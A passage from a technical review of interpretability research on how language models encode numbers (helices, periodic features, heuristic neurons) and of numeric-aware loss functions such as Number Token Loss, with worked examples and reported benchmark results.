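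GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained from scratch. When Zhou and colleagues gave it pretrained token embeddings, kept these fixed and trained everything else from random weights, it learned faster and reached 100% in all five runs. The small model had evidently lacked good number embeddings. However, pretrained embeddings also contain information about the size of numbers, so the experiment does not prove that the waves alone caused the improvement.

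Models without any extra training on addition also make errors consistent with this account. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J and Phi-2 four worked examples, 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. All of the errors made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which needed no examples, were multiples of 10. A model that gets the last digit right but estimates the size of the sum poorly would produce this pattern, but so could a slip in the tens digit. The pattern is therefore only suggestive for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because nobody outside OpenAI can inspect their internals.

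### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, turned these observations into a formula for the vector that represents a number. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. According to their model, the vector for *a* is a fixed matrix *C* multiplied by a list of nine values:

*a*, together with cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

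In an ordinary helix, a point moves around one circle as it moves along a line. Here, four circles share one line. The numbers 27 and 37 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and differ only along the line and on the circle with period 100.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on a sum with the wrong first number and replacing that number's vector with the one the helix formula gives for the right number. They then measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21 with the helix, compared with 8.34 with the model's own vector for the right number. It rose by 6.83 with the circles alone, and by only 3.09 with a smooth curve that has as many terms as the helix. The line adds little, presumably because a circle with period 100 never repeats between 0 and 99 and so already indicates size. A helix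 fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for *a* + *b*, and later MLPs convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm. They could not isolate how the MLPs perform the central step, building the helix for *a* + *b*, but they suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as networks trained on modular arithmetic.

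The helix account is incomplete in other ways too. The helix for *a* + *b* explains Llama-3.1-8B less well than the other two models. GPT-J's number vectors also jump at 100, so the model seems to represent three-digit numbers somewhat differently. On three other tasks (dividing by 5 and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, and solving *x* − *a* = 0), the helix did worse than the nine directions in which the number vectors vary most, so the vectors must contain useful structure that the helix leaves out.

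### Narrow rules and waves

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined individual MLP neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Llama3-8B, and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the models use a "bag of heuristics" and no coherent algorithm. When Llama3-8B computes 226 − 68 = 158, for example, a neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons activate when the first number is even, or when an operand falls in a certain range. Each of these neurons slightly raises the logit of the correct answer.

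About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each operation, and Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of them to at least one type of rule. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the questions to which the rule applies by 29 points on average, from 95%, and lowered it less on other questions. Removing neurons whose rules apply to a particular question reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of other important neurons. The rules clearly matter, although people defined the categories and counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap exceeded 0.6.

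In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found similar rules in the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method, from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces MLP neurons with a larger set of more interpretable features and traces how these influence one another. For 36 + 59, some features estimate the size of the sum. Others work like an entry in an addition table, reacting to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 and promoting answers ending in 5. The researchers say that the method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that its diagrams of these influences are hypotheses until interventions in the original model confirm them.

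The two views conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5 is one case of addition modulo 10, and a full set of such rules would be the whole modulo-10 addition table. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 supplies part of the estimate of the result's size. It is still unclear whether many such narrow neurons together form a pattern as orderly as a wave.

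In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identify 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition. They make up 0.2% of the neurons in the layer 18 MLP, but removing them cuts accuracy from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing all the others in the layer leaves accuracy at 86%. The neurons form separate groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron contributes a vector in a plane where direction represents the residue modulo its group's period, and the vectors in a group add up to one that points to the correct residue. Viewed alone, one of these neurons looks like a heuristic, because in questions about the time of day its two inputs respond to starting hours that are multiples of 5 and to delays that leave remainder 1 modulo 5.

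Two of the 28 neurons deal with parity, the shortest wave. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two, probability moved from the right answer to its immediate neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

The same neurons handle questions about months. When asked which month is six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B first computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the intermediate result into the model's computation of an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. The model represents the months on a circle of twelve but doesn't use that circle to add them, whereas a network trained on addition modulo 12 presumably would. It reuses its ordinary addition mechanism, which has periods suited to decimal numbers.

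Nikankin and colleagues still have a point about generality. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation matter only for that operation, so no single set of waves explains all four operations. Feucht and colleagues' evidence covers only addition in one layer of one model. In that case, at least, the model builds its periodic code from the heuristics.

### Spikes that carry no usable residue

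A Fourier transform of a model's number embeddings shows a wave as a spike at its period, and researchers had taken such spikes as a sign that the model encodes the corresponding residues. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes all four GPT-2-XL authors, shows that the spikes are not reliable evidence of this. The team found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, recurrent language models and older word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People presumably write round numbers such as 50 more often than 47 or 53, and any preference that repeats at regular intervals produces a spike.

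Fu and colleagues therefore also test whether a linear probe can read a number's residue from its embedding, scoring probes from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). They trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. For residues modulo 10, the transformer scored 85 (87% accuracy), and Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network, scored 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored about 0, although its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

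A theorem in the same paper explains how this is possible. If the embeddings have no power at period *T* or at fractions of it, such as *T*/2, then all the residue classes have the same average, so a linear probe can't use differences between averages to separate them. (Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can then beat guessing, which is slightly too strong because classes with equal averages can still differ in spread.) But power at period *T* doesn't ensure that a probe will work, since it can be arbitrarily large while the best linear probe stays arbitrarily close to guessing.

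The proof uses a code with only one dimension. Write a number as *n* = 10*m* + *r*, where *r* is its last digit, and give it the position

*A* × *r* + *B* × *m*

For the numbers from 0 to 999 with *A* = 5, if *B* = 0.03, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38 and those ending in 8 start at 40, so the last digits form ten separate groups. If *B* = 50, the position is 5*n*, and the last digits cycle from 0 to 9 along the line. A linear classifier can divide a line into at most ten stretches, one per digit, so its accuracy in the second case is at most 10.9%. The total power at period 10 and its fractions is the same in both cases because it depends only on *A*.

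How well the classes separate depends on the distance between them relative to the spread within each class, measured in the same directions. In the LSTM, the periodic signal lies along directions in which numbers with the same last digit also vary widely. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, raised the LSTM's score from chance to 39 for modulo 10 and 85 for modulo 2. The architecture therefore affects the score, even though it hardly changes the spikes.

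### What in the text teaches the last digit

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer fixed and removed information from its training. The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change, while the probe scores fell.

| Change to the training | Probe score modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
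| No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged for a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies unchanged | about 0 |

The surrounding words evidently carry much of the information, since the score is still 45 when the model can never relate one number to another. Numbers that appear together add more information. The model learns nothing usable about the last digit from the counts alone, although they are enough to produce the spikes.

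Both the spikes and the probe scores grew smoothly during training, without the sudden jump seen in grokking. In eight existing pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, the probe scores for residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 are all above 98. The probes can't read residues modulo 7 in most of these models, but the score for DeepSeek-V3 is 84.

Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of their transformers on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The model pretrained on normal text learned faster than the one pretrained on text with randomly replaced numbers. This fits the idea that readable residues help with arithmetic, but random replacement also removes everything else a model could learn about numbers from text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the residues.

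### Tokens that make addition wrap

Addition can also produce readable residues, depending on how the tokenizer splits the numbers. Llama 3's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits. In 734,621 + 508,457 = 1,243,078, the last groups add up to 1,078, so the model has to write 078 and carry 1. The next groups give 734 + 508 + 1 = 1,243, so it writes 243 and carries 1 again. Each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, so the task is modular addition with carries.

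Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 all fit exactly into 1,000, because 1,000 = 2³ × 5³. Fu and colleagues' models also use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so learning to predict residues directly changes the number embeddings. When they trained transformers from scratch on sums of up to nine digits, the probes were nearly perfect modulo 2, 5 and 10 with both optimisers they tried.

If both numbers and their sum are below 1,000, each is a single token and the sum never wraps around. The training data would look the same if the modulus were 1,000, 1,111 or absent, so training doesn't favour any period. The learned waves varied with the optimiser and the random start, and the probes' accuracy stayed near chance. This agrees with the results from the GPT-2 models that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch, whose sums were also single tokens. In a further test on six-digit addition,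 residues were readable with a tokenizer that split numbers into three-digit groups, but not with one that made most numbers single tokens.

Models can still learn single-token addition. One of Fu and colleagues' runs suddenly generalised after fitting its training sums, while another with the same optimiser never did. Single-token addition does not require a particular representation of numbers, whereas the small modular networks were trained on sums that wrap around, which favoured circular representations.

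The base in which numbers are written determines the periods a model learns. Probes could recover residues modulo 3, 5 and 15 after training on base-15 addition, but recovered none after training on base 16. Fu and colleagues attribute this difference to 10 and 15 each being a product of two coprime factors greater than 1, which 16 is not. That can't be the full explanation, because networks trained on arithmetic modulo 113 learn circular representations even though 113 is prime.

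### Exact values in the embeddings

Linear probes for residues recover only part of the information in an embedding. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the exact number, from 0 to 999, from the embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Earlier probes assumed that numbers lie along a line and recovered them inaccurately. The new probe compares an embedding with sines and cosines, and in nearly every model it was almost always right, including on numbers left out of its training. It never found the right value when given random vectors or embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers, so the pattern was not simply an artifact of the probe.

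OLMo 2 32B is the exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern and the probe decodes numbers from them poorly, yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Accurate arithmetic therefore doesn't require waves in the input embeddings. Kadlčík and colleagues did not determine whether the model forms a periodic code in later layers or uses another method.

There was some connection between misread embeddings and wrong answers. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread four tokens: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting only those embeddings to fit the wave pattern reduced the error rate on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. Across the models, however, only zero to about 41% of errors involved a misread number, so most arithmetic errors must arise later, when the model combines numbers it has represented well.

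### Near answers and exact ones

Representing size accurately is not enough for exact addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, with an excellent fit (R² = 0.997). They then tried to add numbers by summing their positions on the line and choosing the number nearest the result. This gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Small deviations that hardly affect the fit are large enough to turn 57 into 58. Circles with short periods tolerate such deviations because neighbouring numbers are far apart on them.

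Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are exactly 10 too low and 27.9% are exactly 10 too high. These errors are no more common when the units digits produce a carry, which suggests that dropped carries don't explain the low answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the errors arise when the model converts the helix into logits, because the wave with period 10 also raises the logits of the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer.

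If the answer is 108, a loss that rewards nearness treats 109 as much better than 118, although 118 has all the short waves right and 109 has the wrong parity and last digit. Such a loss could help a model like GPT-J, which needs a better estimate of size to reject 118. It would help less with the GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch. With cross-entropy alone, that model already came within 2 of every answer, and a distance penalty punishes such small errors least.

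## How numeric-aware losses work

The formula for a distance penalty determines how much a small error adds to the loss. The losses below all use the probabilities *p*₀ to *p*₉ that a model gives to the ten digits at one position, where *y* is the correct digit. Most add a weighted penalty to cross-entropy.

As a running example, let *y* = 4. The "near" prediction puts 0.60 on 4, 0.30 on 5, 0.03 on 9 and 0.01 on each of the other seven digits. The "far" prediction swaps the probabilities of 5 and 9, so most of its error is on 9.

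| Loss | Near prediction | Far prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| NTL-MSE | 0.19 | 2.31 |
| NTL-WAS | 0.64 | 1.72 |
| Gaussian-smoothed labels | 1.02 | 1.27 |
| DIST²Loss (soft distance targets) | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| SMMD (kernel-based) | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Digit Entropy Loss (DEL) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The rows use different scales and the losses carry different weights in training, so values can only be compared within a row. Cross-entropy and DEL penalise the two predictions equally, while the other five losses penalise the far one more.

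### Number Token Loss

Zausinger and colleagues propose two versions of the Number Token Loss. NTL-MSE takes the average digit, weighted by probability, and squares its distance from the right one:

(*y* − Σ *k* *p*ₖ)²

The near prediction averages 4.44 and the far one 5.52, which gives 0.44² = 0.19 and 1.52² = 2.31.

Averaging lets errors cancel in NTL-MSE. If the label is 4 and the model puts half its probability on 0 and half on 8, the average is 4 and the loss is zero, even though the model gives the correct digit zero probability. The gradient is also zero, so NTL-MSE does nothing to correct this prediction. Cross-entropy does correct it, because the loss grows without limit as the correct digit's probability approaches zero.

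NTL-WAS removes the false minimum. It is a Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work means probability times the distance it moves. Here all the probability has to move to a single digit, so the formula is simply the average distance from it:

Σ *p*ₖ |*k* − *y*|

The prediction split between 0 and 8 now has a loss of 4. Zausinger and colleagues recommend this version and add it to cross-entropy with a default weight of 0.3.

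Both versions use probabilities that the softmax computes over number tokens alone. Suppose the model gives 99% to some word, 0.9% to the right digit and 0.1% to other digits. The right digit has 90% of the probability among digits, so the penalty is small even though the model is about to write a word. The developers warn in ai4sd's *ntloss.core*, the documentation for the loss's software package, that the published version can therefore give an incorrect loss. The package now scales the penalty by the probability on number tokens and adds a second term, which is slightly more than the largest possible penalty, scaled by the probability on all other tokens.

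### Soft targets

Another approach changes the label. Gaussian smoothing, which comes from a drug-design model called Token-Mol, replaces the single right digit with a bell curve around it:

*q*ₖ proportional to exp(−(*k* − *y*)² / 2σ²)

The loss is the cross-entropy −Σ *q*ₖ ln *p*ₖ. With σ = 0.5, the value that Zausinger and colleagues found best, the target for a 4 is 79% on 4 and 11% each on 3 and 5. They object that this uncertainty is fabricated, since the label is 4. A model that matched these targets perfectly would still choose the right digit if it always took the most probable one. If it sampled instead, it would get a three-digit answer right only about half the time (0.79³ = 0.49).

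Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models*, use nearly the same curve in DIST²Loss. Their target for digits is

*q*ₖ proportional to exp(−(*k* − *y*)² / τ), with τ = 1

which is wider, with 56% on 4 and 21% each on 3 and 5. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ *q*ₖ ln(*q*ₖ/*p*ₖ), which is zero only when the prediction matches the target. They derive the target from reinforcement learning. If each digit earned a reward equal to minus its distance, and training also rewarded keeping the probabilities spread out, this distribution would be the best strategy. The loss trains towards it directly, without having to sample answers.

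Unlike Gaussian smoothing, DIST²Loss keeps ordinary cross-entropy and adds its penalty with weight 0.1. The penalty's soft target gives the right digit a probability of 56%, but the total loss is lowest when the model gives that digit (1 + 0.1 × 0.56)/1.1, or about 96%, so much less probability goes to the other digits than in the soft target.

### The kernel-based loss

SMMD, the 2026 loss from Zuo and colleagues, starts from the difference between the prediction and the label. Let *r*ₖ = *p*ₖ for each wrong digit and *p*ₖ − 1 for the right one. A kernel measures how similar two digits are:

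*K*ⱼₖ = exp(−(*j* − *k*)² / 8)

so that neighbours have similarity 0.88, and digits five apart 0.04. The first part of the loss is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

Σ *K*ⱼₖ *r*ⱼ *r*ₖ over all pairs of digits

In the near prediction, 4 has *r* = −0.4 and 5 has *r* = 0.3. These largely cancel because the two digits are similar, and the sum is 0.04. In the far prediction, the excess is on 9, so little cancels and the sum is 0.21. The kernel levels off with distance, so errors of five and nine receive almost the same penalty, whereas the NTL-WAS penalty keeps growing.

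The second part is a smoothness penalty,

(α/2) Σ *K*ⱼₖ (*r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ)²

with α about 0.12 for ten digits. It is meant to keep the errors on neighbouring digits similar. In the example, however, it works against closeness: it is 0.14 for the near prediction and 0.10 for the far one, because an excess right next to a shortfall is a sharp jump. The total still favours the near prediction, but by less than the MMD part alone.

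### Digit Entropy Loss

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, keep a special penalty for digits but drop the distance. They want the model to be decisive about numbers, which means giving its digit distribution low entropy (little spread). Minimising entropy alone would be no use, since certainty about a wrong digit also has zero entropy. They therefore weight each digit's probability by a measure of how wrong the model is about that digit:

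Σ *p*ₖ *B*ₖ

A sigmoid turns each digit's logit into a separate yes-or-no probability *s*ₖ. For the right digit, *B*ₖ = −ln *s*ₖ, and for every other digit, *B*ₖ = −ln(1 − *s*ₖ). If each logit equals the logarithm of the digit's probability, both example predictions receive a penalty of 0.67. Swapping the logits of any two wrong digits leaves the penalty unchanged.

DEL also must be combined with cross-entropy. If the logit is −20 for 5 and −40 for every other digit, the softmax puts almost all the probability on 5, but the penalty is practically zero because every yes-or-no probability is tiny.

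### Near a correct answer

The gradient shows what each loss does once the model is nearly right. Suppose the model gives the correct digit, 4, probability *P* = 0.99 and a single wrong digit the remaining 0.01. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the logit of 4, before weighting. A negative number means that training lowers that logit.

| Loss | Push on the right digit's logit | Wrong digit is 5 | Wrong digit is 9 |
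|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 − *P* | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| NTL-MSE | 2*P* × (error of the average digit)² | 0.0002 | 0.005 |
| NTL-WAS | *P* × average distance | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Gaussian-smoothed labels | *q* − *P*, where *q* is the target for 4 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| DIST²Loss | *q* − *P* | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| SMMD | 2*cP*(1 − *P*)², with *c* = 1.4 for 5 and 2.6 for 9 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| DEL | *P* × (penalty − *B* + 1 − *s*), with *B* and *s* for 4 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

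(The DEL figures assume that the wrong digit's logit is 0.)

NTL-MSE and SMMD nearly vanish when the remaining error is small, since both depend on its square. They can help a model that is far from the answer, but cross-entropy has to correct the last small error. NTL-WAS still corrects the model in proportion to the remaining error. Soft targets lower the probability of the right digit, because the model already gives it a higher probability than the target does.

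When Zheng and colleagues measured this effect, the entropy of digit predictions was about 0.1 after ordinary training, lower with NTL and above 1 with DIST²Loss. A model at the 96% optimum would have an entropy of only about 0.2, so their training probably gave the soft targets more influence than a weight of 0.1 implies.

NTL-WAS also acts on the wrong digits. Its gradient for digit *k* is *p*ₖ times the difference between that digit's distance and the average distance, so the penalty raises wrong digits that are closer than average to the right one. In the far prediction the average distance is 1.72, so the penalty raises 3 and 5 along with 4. At weight 0.3, cross-entropy outweighs this effect, and 3 and 5 still fall. At weight 2, which Zuo and colleagues found best for NTL in two tests, 3 and 5 rise. Zheng and colleagues describe the result as a gradual shift of probability from distant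 digits to near ones and finally to the right one. Once the right digit has more than 8/9 of the probability, the penalty lowers every wrong digit.

### The case for adding distance

Zausinger and colleagues argue that cross-entropy does not use information the trainer already has. The order of the digits is known in advance, but the model has to learn it from examples. A distance penalty is larger the further a prediction is from the answer, so even a wrong prediction provides information about the direction of the answer.

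If so, the model should need fewer examples. In their experiments, a small GPT-2 trained with NTL needed fewer passes through the data to reach a given percentage error on multiplication, especially with long factors. Chung and colleagues make the same argument for DIST²Loss and found the clearest gains in robot control with only about 1,000 examples. Both results fit the argument, but percentage error is close to what NTL trains for and is a poor measure of how often the model gets the product exactly right.

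The losses also add little overhead to training. According to Zausinger and colleagues, NTL-WAS adds about 1% to the time needed to compute the loss, which is a small part of a training step. They conclude that there is no reason not to use it in pretraining. Zuo and colleagues measured whole training steps and found an overhead of 7% to 11% for NTL and 2% to 3% for SMMD.

All of this assumes that distance between digits is a good guide to distance between numbers.

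### 199, 200 and 300

A loss that adds up digit distances can penalize a close answer more than a distant one. Suppose the right answer is 200. The answer 199 is off by only 1, but its digits are off by 1, 9 and 9, which add up to 19. The answer 300 is off by 100, yet its digit distances add up to 1 because only its first digit is wrong. Cross-entropy has the same bias in a weaker form, since 199 has three wrong digits and 300 has one, and adding digit distance makes the bias worse.

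*Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (Fei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example against cross-entropy. For a target of 0.98, 1.98 matches more digits than 1.01, although it is much further away. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) points out that 101 and 200 each differ from 100 by 1 in a single digit.

Teacher forcing reduces the problem because training never compares complete numbers. Suppose the correct answer is 200 and a model is undecided between 200 and 199. At the first position it gives 2 and 1 half the probability each, so NTL-WAS is 0.5. The model then receives the correct 2, which rules out 199. It confidently predicts 0 for both remaining digits and adds no further loss. A model undecided between 200 and 300 also has a loss of 0.5. This is better than a ratio of 19 to 1, but the two errors get the same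 loss even though 199 is off by 1 and 300 is off by 100.

This benefit depends on writing the most significant digit first. In the reversed format that helps small transformers add, 200 becomes 002 and 199 becomes 991. A model that gives 200 and 199 equal probability now splits its first digit between 0 and 9, for a penalty of 4.5, while the penalty for an equal split between 200 and 300 is still 0.5. A digit-distance penalty is therefore poorly suited to one of the most useful formats for exact addition.

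### Place-value weights and whole numbers

An obvious repair is to give earlier digits more weight. Fei and colleagues do this in their Numerical Token Integrity Loss (NTIL), which multiplies the distance at each position by

(1 + σ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ⁻¹

where *n* is the number of digits and *i* counts from 0 at the leading digit. With σ = 0.2, the setting that Zuo and colleagues used, the weights for a three-digit number are 1.44, 1.2 and 1. DIST²Loss has place weights as well, and Zheng and colleagues add them to DEL, with 1 for units, 3 for tens, 5 for hundreds and slightly decreasing weights after the decimal point.

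Such weights penalize an error in the hundreds more than an error in the units, but they cannot give 199 a lower loss than 300 when the target is 200. Both answers have a first digit that is off by 1, and 199 has two more wrong digits, so its loss is higher under any positive weights. With the true place values as weights, 300 has a loss of 100 and 199 has a loss of 100 + 90 + 9 = 199. The numerical error of 199 is only 1 because its digit errors have opposite signs and mostly cancel (100 − 90 − 9 = 1), but a sum of absolute distances ignores the signs.

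A loss on the whole number does. NTIL assembles the predicted digits into a number *X* and compares it with the true number *Y*:

|*X* − *Y*| / max(*X*, *Y*) and ln(max(*X*, *Y*) / min(*X*, *Y*))

NTIL compares the full predicted number with the target using two measures, their difference divided by the larger number and the natural log of their ratio. For a target of 200, a prediction of 199 scores about 0.005 on both, while 300 scores 0.33 and 0.41. Choosing the most probable digit gives no useful gradient, so Fei and colleagues approximate the choice with a Gumbel-softmax, which nearly selects one digit but still lets the gradient through. Zuo and colleagues found that NTIL doubled or tripled the time for a training step.

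Teacher forcing creates a different problem. Suppose the correct answer is 200, but the model slightly prefers 199. It predicts 1 first, then receives the correct 2 and predicts 0 and 0. These digits form 100, which the model would never have written on its own. Fei and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but their loss presumably has it whenever it uses ordinary teacher-forced predictions.

Chen and colleagues avoid it by having the model generate the complete number, with each token conditioned on the model's own earlier output. They then use reinforcement learning with minus the squared error as the reward, so for a target of 100, an answer of 101 gets a much higher reward than 200. They apply this after ordinary cross-entropy training. The drawback is that the model has to generate sample answers at every reinforcement learning step.

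### Distance around a circle

For modular answers, a straight-line distance puts 0 and *p* − 1 furthest apart, even though they are neighbours. Training on this distance also encourages an uncertain network to guess near the middle of the range. If the answer modulo 97 is equally likely to be any residue, always guessing 48 gives an average distance of about 24 and always guessing 0 gives 48, although both guesses are equally likely to be right.

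A circular cost fixes both faults. It takes the shorter way round:

min(|*j* − *k*|, *p* − |*j* − *k*|)

With circular distance, every constant guess has the same average loss. For decimal digits (*p* = 10), the digit-by-digit circular distances between 199 and 200 add up to 3, compared with 19 for absolute differences, which suits errors caused by a wrong carry.

NTL-WAS can use this cost without any other change. Zausinger and colleagues note that the cost can be any table of values for pairs of tokens, and they mention modular arithmetic as a possible use but did not test it. Their only experiments with a different cost compress large distances, which helps with tokenizers that have single tokens for large numbers, where a token such as 1001 could otherwise dominate the loss. Chung and colleagues name angular distance as suitable for rotations, but none of their tasks is modular arithmetic.

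Nobody appears to have published a test of NTL with a circular cost on residue tokens. The closest evidence is the angular loss of Saxena and colleagues, which also changes the form of the output. A proper test would need a control with the residues shuffled around the circle. It would also need a smaller NTL weight than usual, because the straight-line penalty for an untrained network modulo 97 averages about 32. Even at weight 0.3, that penalty would be about twice the cross-entropy.

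### When a near miss is worth something

Whether a loss should use numeric distance depends on what the number is for. When a model estimates a length, the position of an object in a picture or how funny people will find a joke, a slightly wrong answer is nearly as good as the right one, so a loss that penalizes errors by size measures what the user cares about. But a near miss on a residue, a telephone number or the sum on an invoice is as useless as any other wrong answer.

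When a model cannot predict a digit any better than chance, it minimizes cross-entropy by giving each digit a probability of 10%. Adding NTL-WAS at weight 0.3 moves the optimum to about 12.5% for 4 and 5 and 7% for 0 and 9. This is a sensible hedge for a rating from 0 to 9, but for the middle digit of a long product it biases the model towards digits that are no more likely than the others.

When only the exact answer counts, a distance penalty can still help indirectly if training reaches the right answer by way of nearby ones. This is plausible for errors where a carry is one too high or too low, but less so where the likely mistakes have the right parity or differ from the answer by exactly 10.

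Zheng and colleagues argue that numerical distance is often the wrong structure for a loss to use, even in ordinary text. Digits in dates, addresses and serial numbers work as symbols, and house number 19 is not especially similar to house number 20. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own loss, which assumes that nearby values have similar meanings and so may not suit category codes or identifiers.

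Zheng and colleagues also fed single digits to Qwen2.5-7B and mapped the vectors from its last layer. The digits were scattered, with 0 closer to 8 than to 1. They infer that numerical distance may conflict with what the model has learned about digits. The map is weak support for treating digits as mere symbols, because a periodic code for numbers would also break up the straight-line order. Such a code could easily place 0 near 8, since both are even. For more direct evidence, they ran an ablation that added NTL's distance term back to DEL, and average accuracy fell slightly.

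They also see a limit to all of these losses. A better digit loss can help a model write 7 when its calculation points to 7, but in their view it does not teach the model to add or multiply.

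## What numeric-aware losses change in measured performance

Each team that proposes a numeric-aware loss reports better results than with cross-entropy alone. The gains in exact-answer accuracy are mostly a few percentage points, usually measured in a single training run, and are partly due to factors other than numerical distance. Improvements in how close predictions are to the correct number are easier to attribute to the loss, and they are most useful when an estimate is enough.

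### T5 on generated mathematics questions

Zausinger and colleagues ran their largest test of NTL on a DeepMind collection of computer-generated questions about linear equations, sequences, arithmetic, remainders and rounding. They trained T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters, on about 26 million questions with numeric answers. They then tested it on 130,000 new questions of the same types and difficulty as the training questions, and on 70,000 harder ones, such as those with larger numbers or longer expressions. The table gives exact-match accuracy.

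| Model and loss | Familiar difficulty | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| T5, cross-entropy | 64% | 36.7% |
| T5 with NTL-MSE | 72% | 42.8% |
| T5 with NTL-WAS | 75% | 43.2% |
| Regression Transformer, cross-entropy | 71% | 40.4% |

NTL-WAS scored highest on both tests, beating cross-entropy by 11 and 6.5 points. On the harder questions, its answers were hardly any closer to the correct values. R² stayed at 0.913, and the average error on a log scale fell by 5%. The results have no error bars, so the spread between training runs is unknown.

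### Single-digit tokens as a confound

T5's standard tokeniser has single tokens for some multi-digit numbers. Zausinger and colleagues replaced it with one that splits every number into digits, which can help a model whichever loss it is trained with. They tested the new tokeniser and the numeric-aware loss separately on T5-Small, which has 60 million parameters, using 100,000 questions on adding and subtracting several integers. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over repeated runs.

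| Tokens | Loss | Familiar difficulty | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 34% ± 1 | 5% ± 0 |
| Standard | With NTL-WAS | 39% ± 0 | 6% ± 0 |
| Single digits | Cross-entropy | 45% ± 1 | 9% ± 0 |
| Single digits | With NTL-WAS | 43% ± 5 | 10% ± 1 |

On the harder questions, single-digit tokens alone raise accuracy from 5% to 9%, and adding NTL raises it by another point. On the familiar questions, single-digit tokens account for the whole gain, and accuracy is two points lower with NTL added, a difference well within the spread between runs. NTL helps on familiar questions if the model keeps the standard tokens.

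The paper's main ablation compares versions and weights of the loss, but it also changes how numbers are tokenized. Its cross-entropy baseline scores 34% on familiar questions and 5% on harder ones, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.81 between its answers and the true ones. All four figures match those for cross-entropy with standard tokens, while the NTL-WAS figures at the default weight match those for NTL-WAS with single-digit tokens. NTL-WAS therefore appears to gain 9 and 5 points, but when both models use single digits, it loses 2 points on familiar questions and gains 1 on harder ones. Of all the variants tried, only NTL combined with Gaussian-smoothed labels beats single-digit cross-entropy on familiar questions, by 48% to 45%. On the harder questions, that combination scores 10%, the same as NTL alone.

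It is unclear whether the larger experiment has the same problem. The paper's set-up describes single-digit tokens for T5, but its results call the baseline "vanilla T5", which could mean standard tokens. The Regression Transformer also writes numbers digit by digit. It uses a separate token for each digit at each decimal place and fixed embeddings that reflect numerical closeness, and it reached 71% and 40.4% with ordinary cross-entropy. If the T5 baseline did use standard tokens, the gain from the loss itself may be closer to the 3 or 4 points by which NTL-WAS leads the Regression Transformer.

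### Products and school problems

Zausinger and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and IBM's Granite models to multiply numbers of up to five digits. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the right answer and the share of that error NTL removes.

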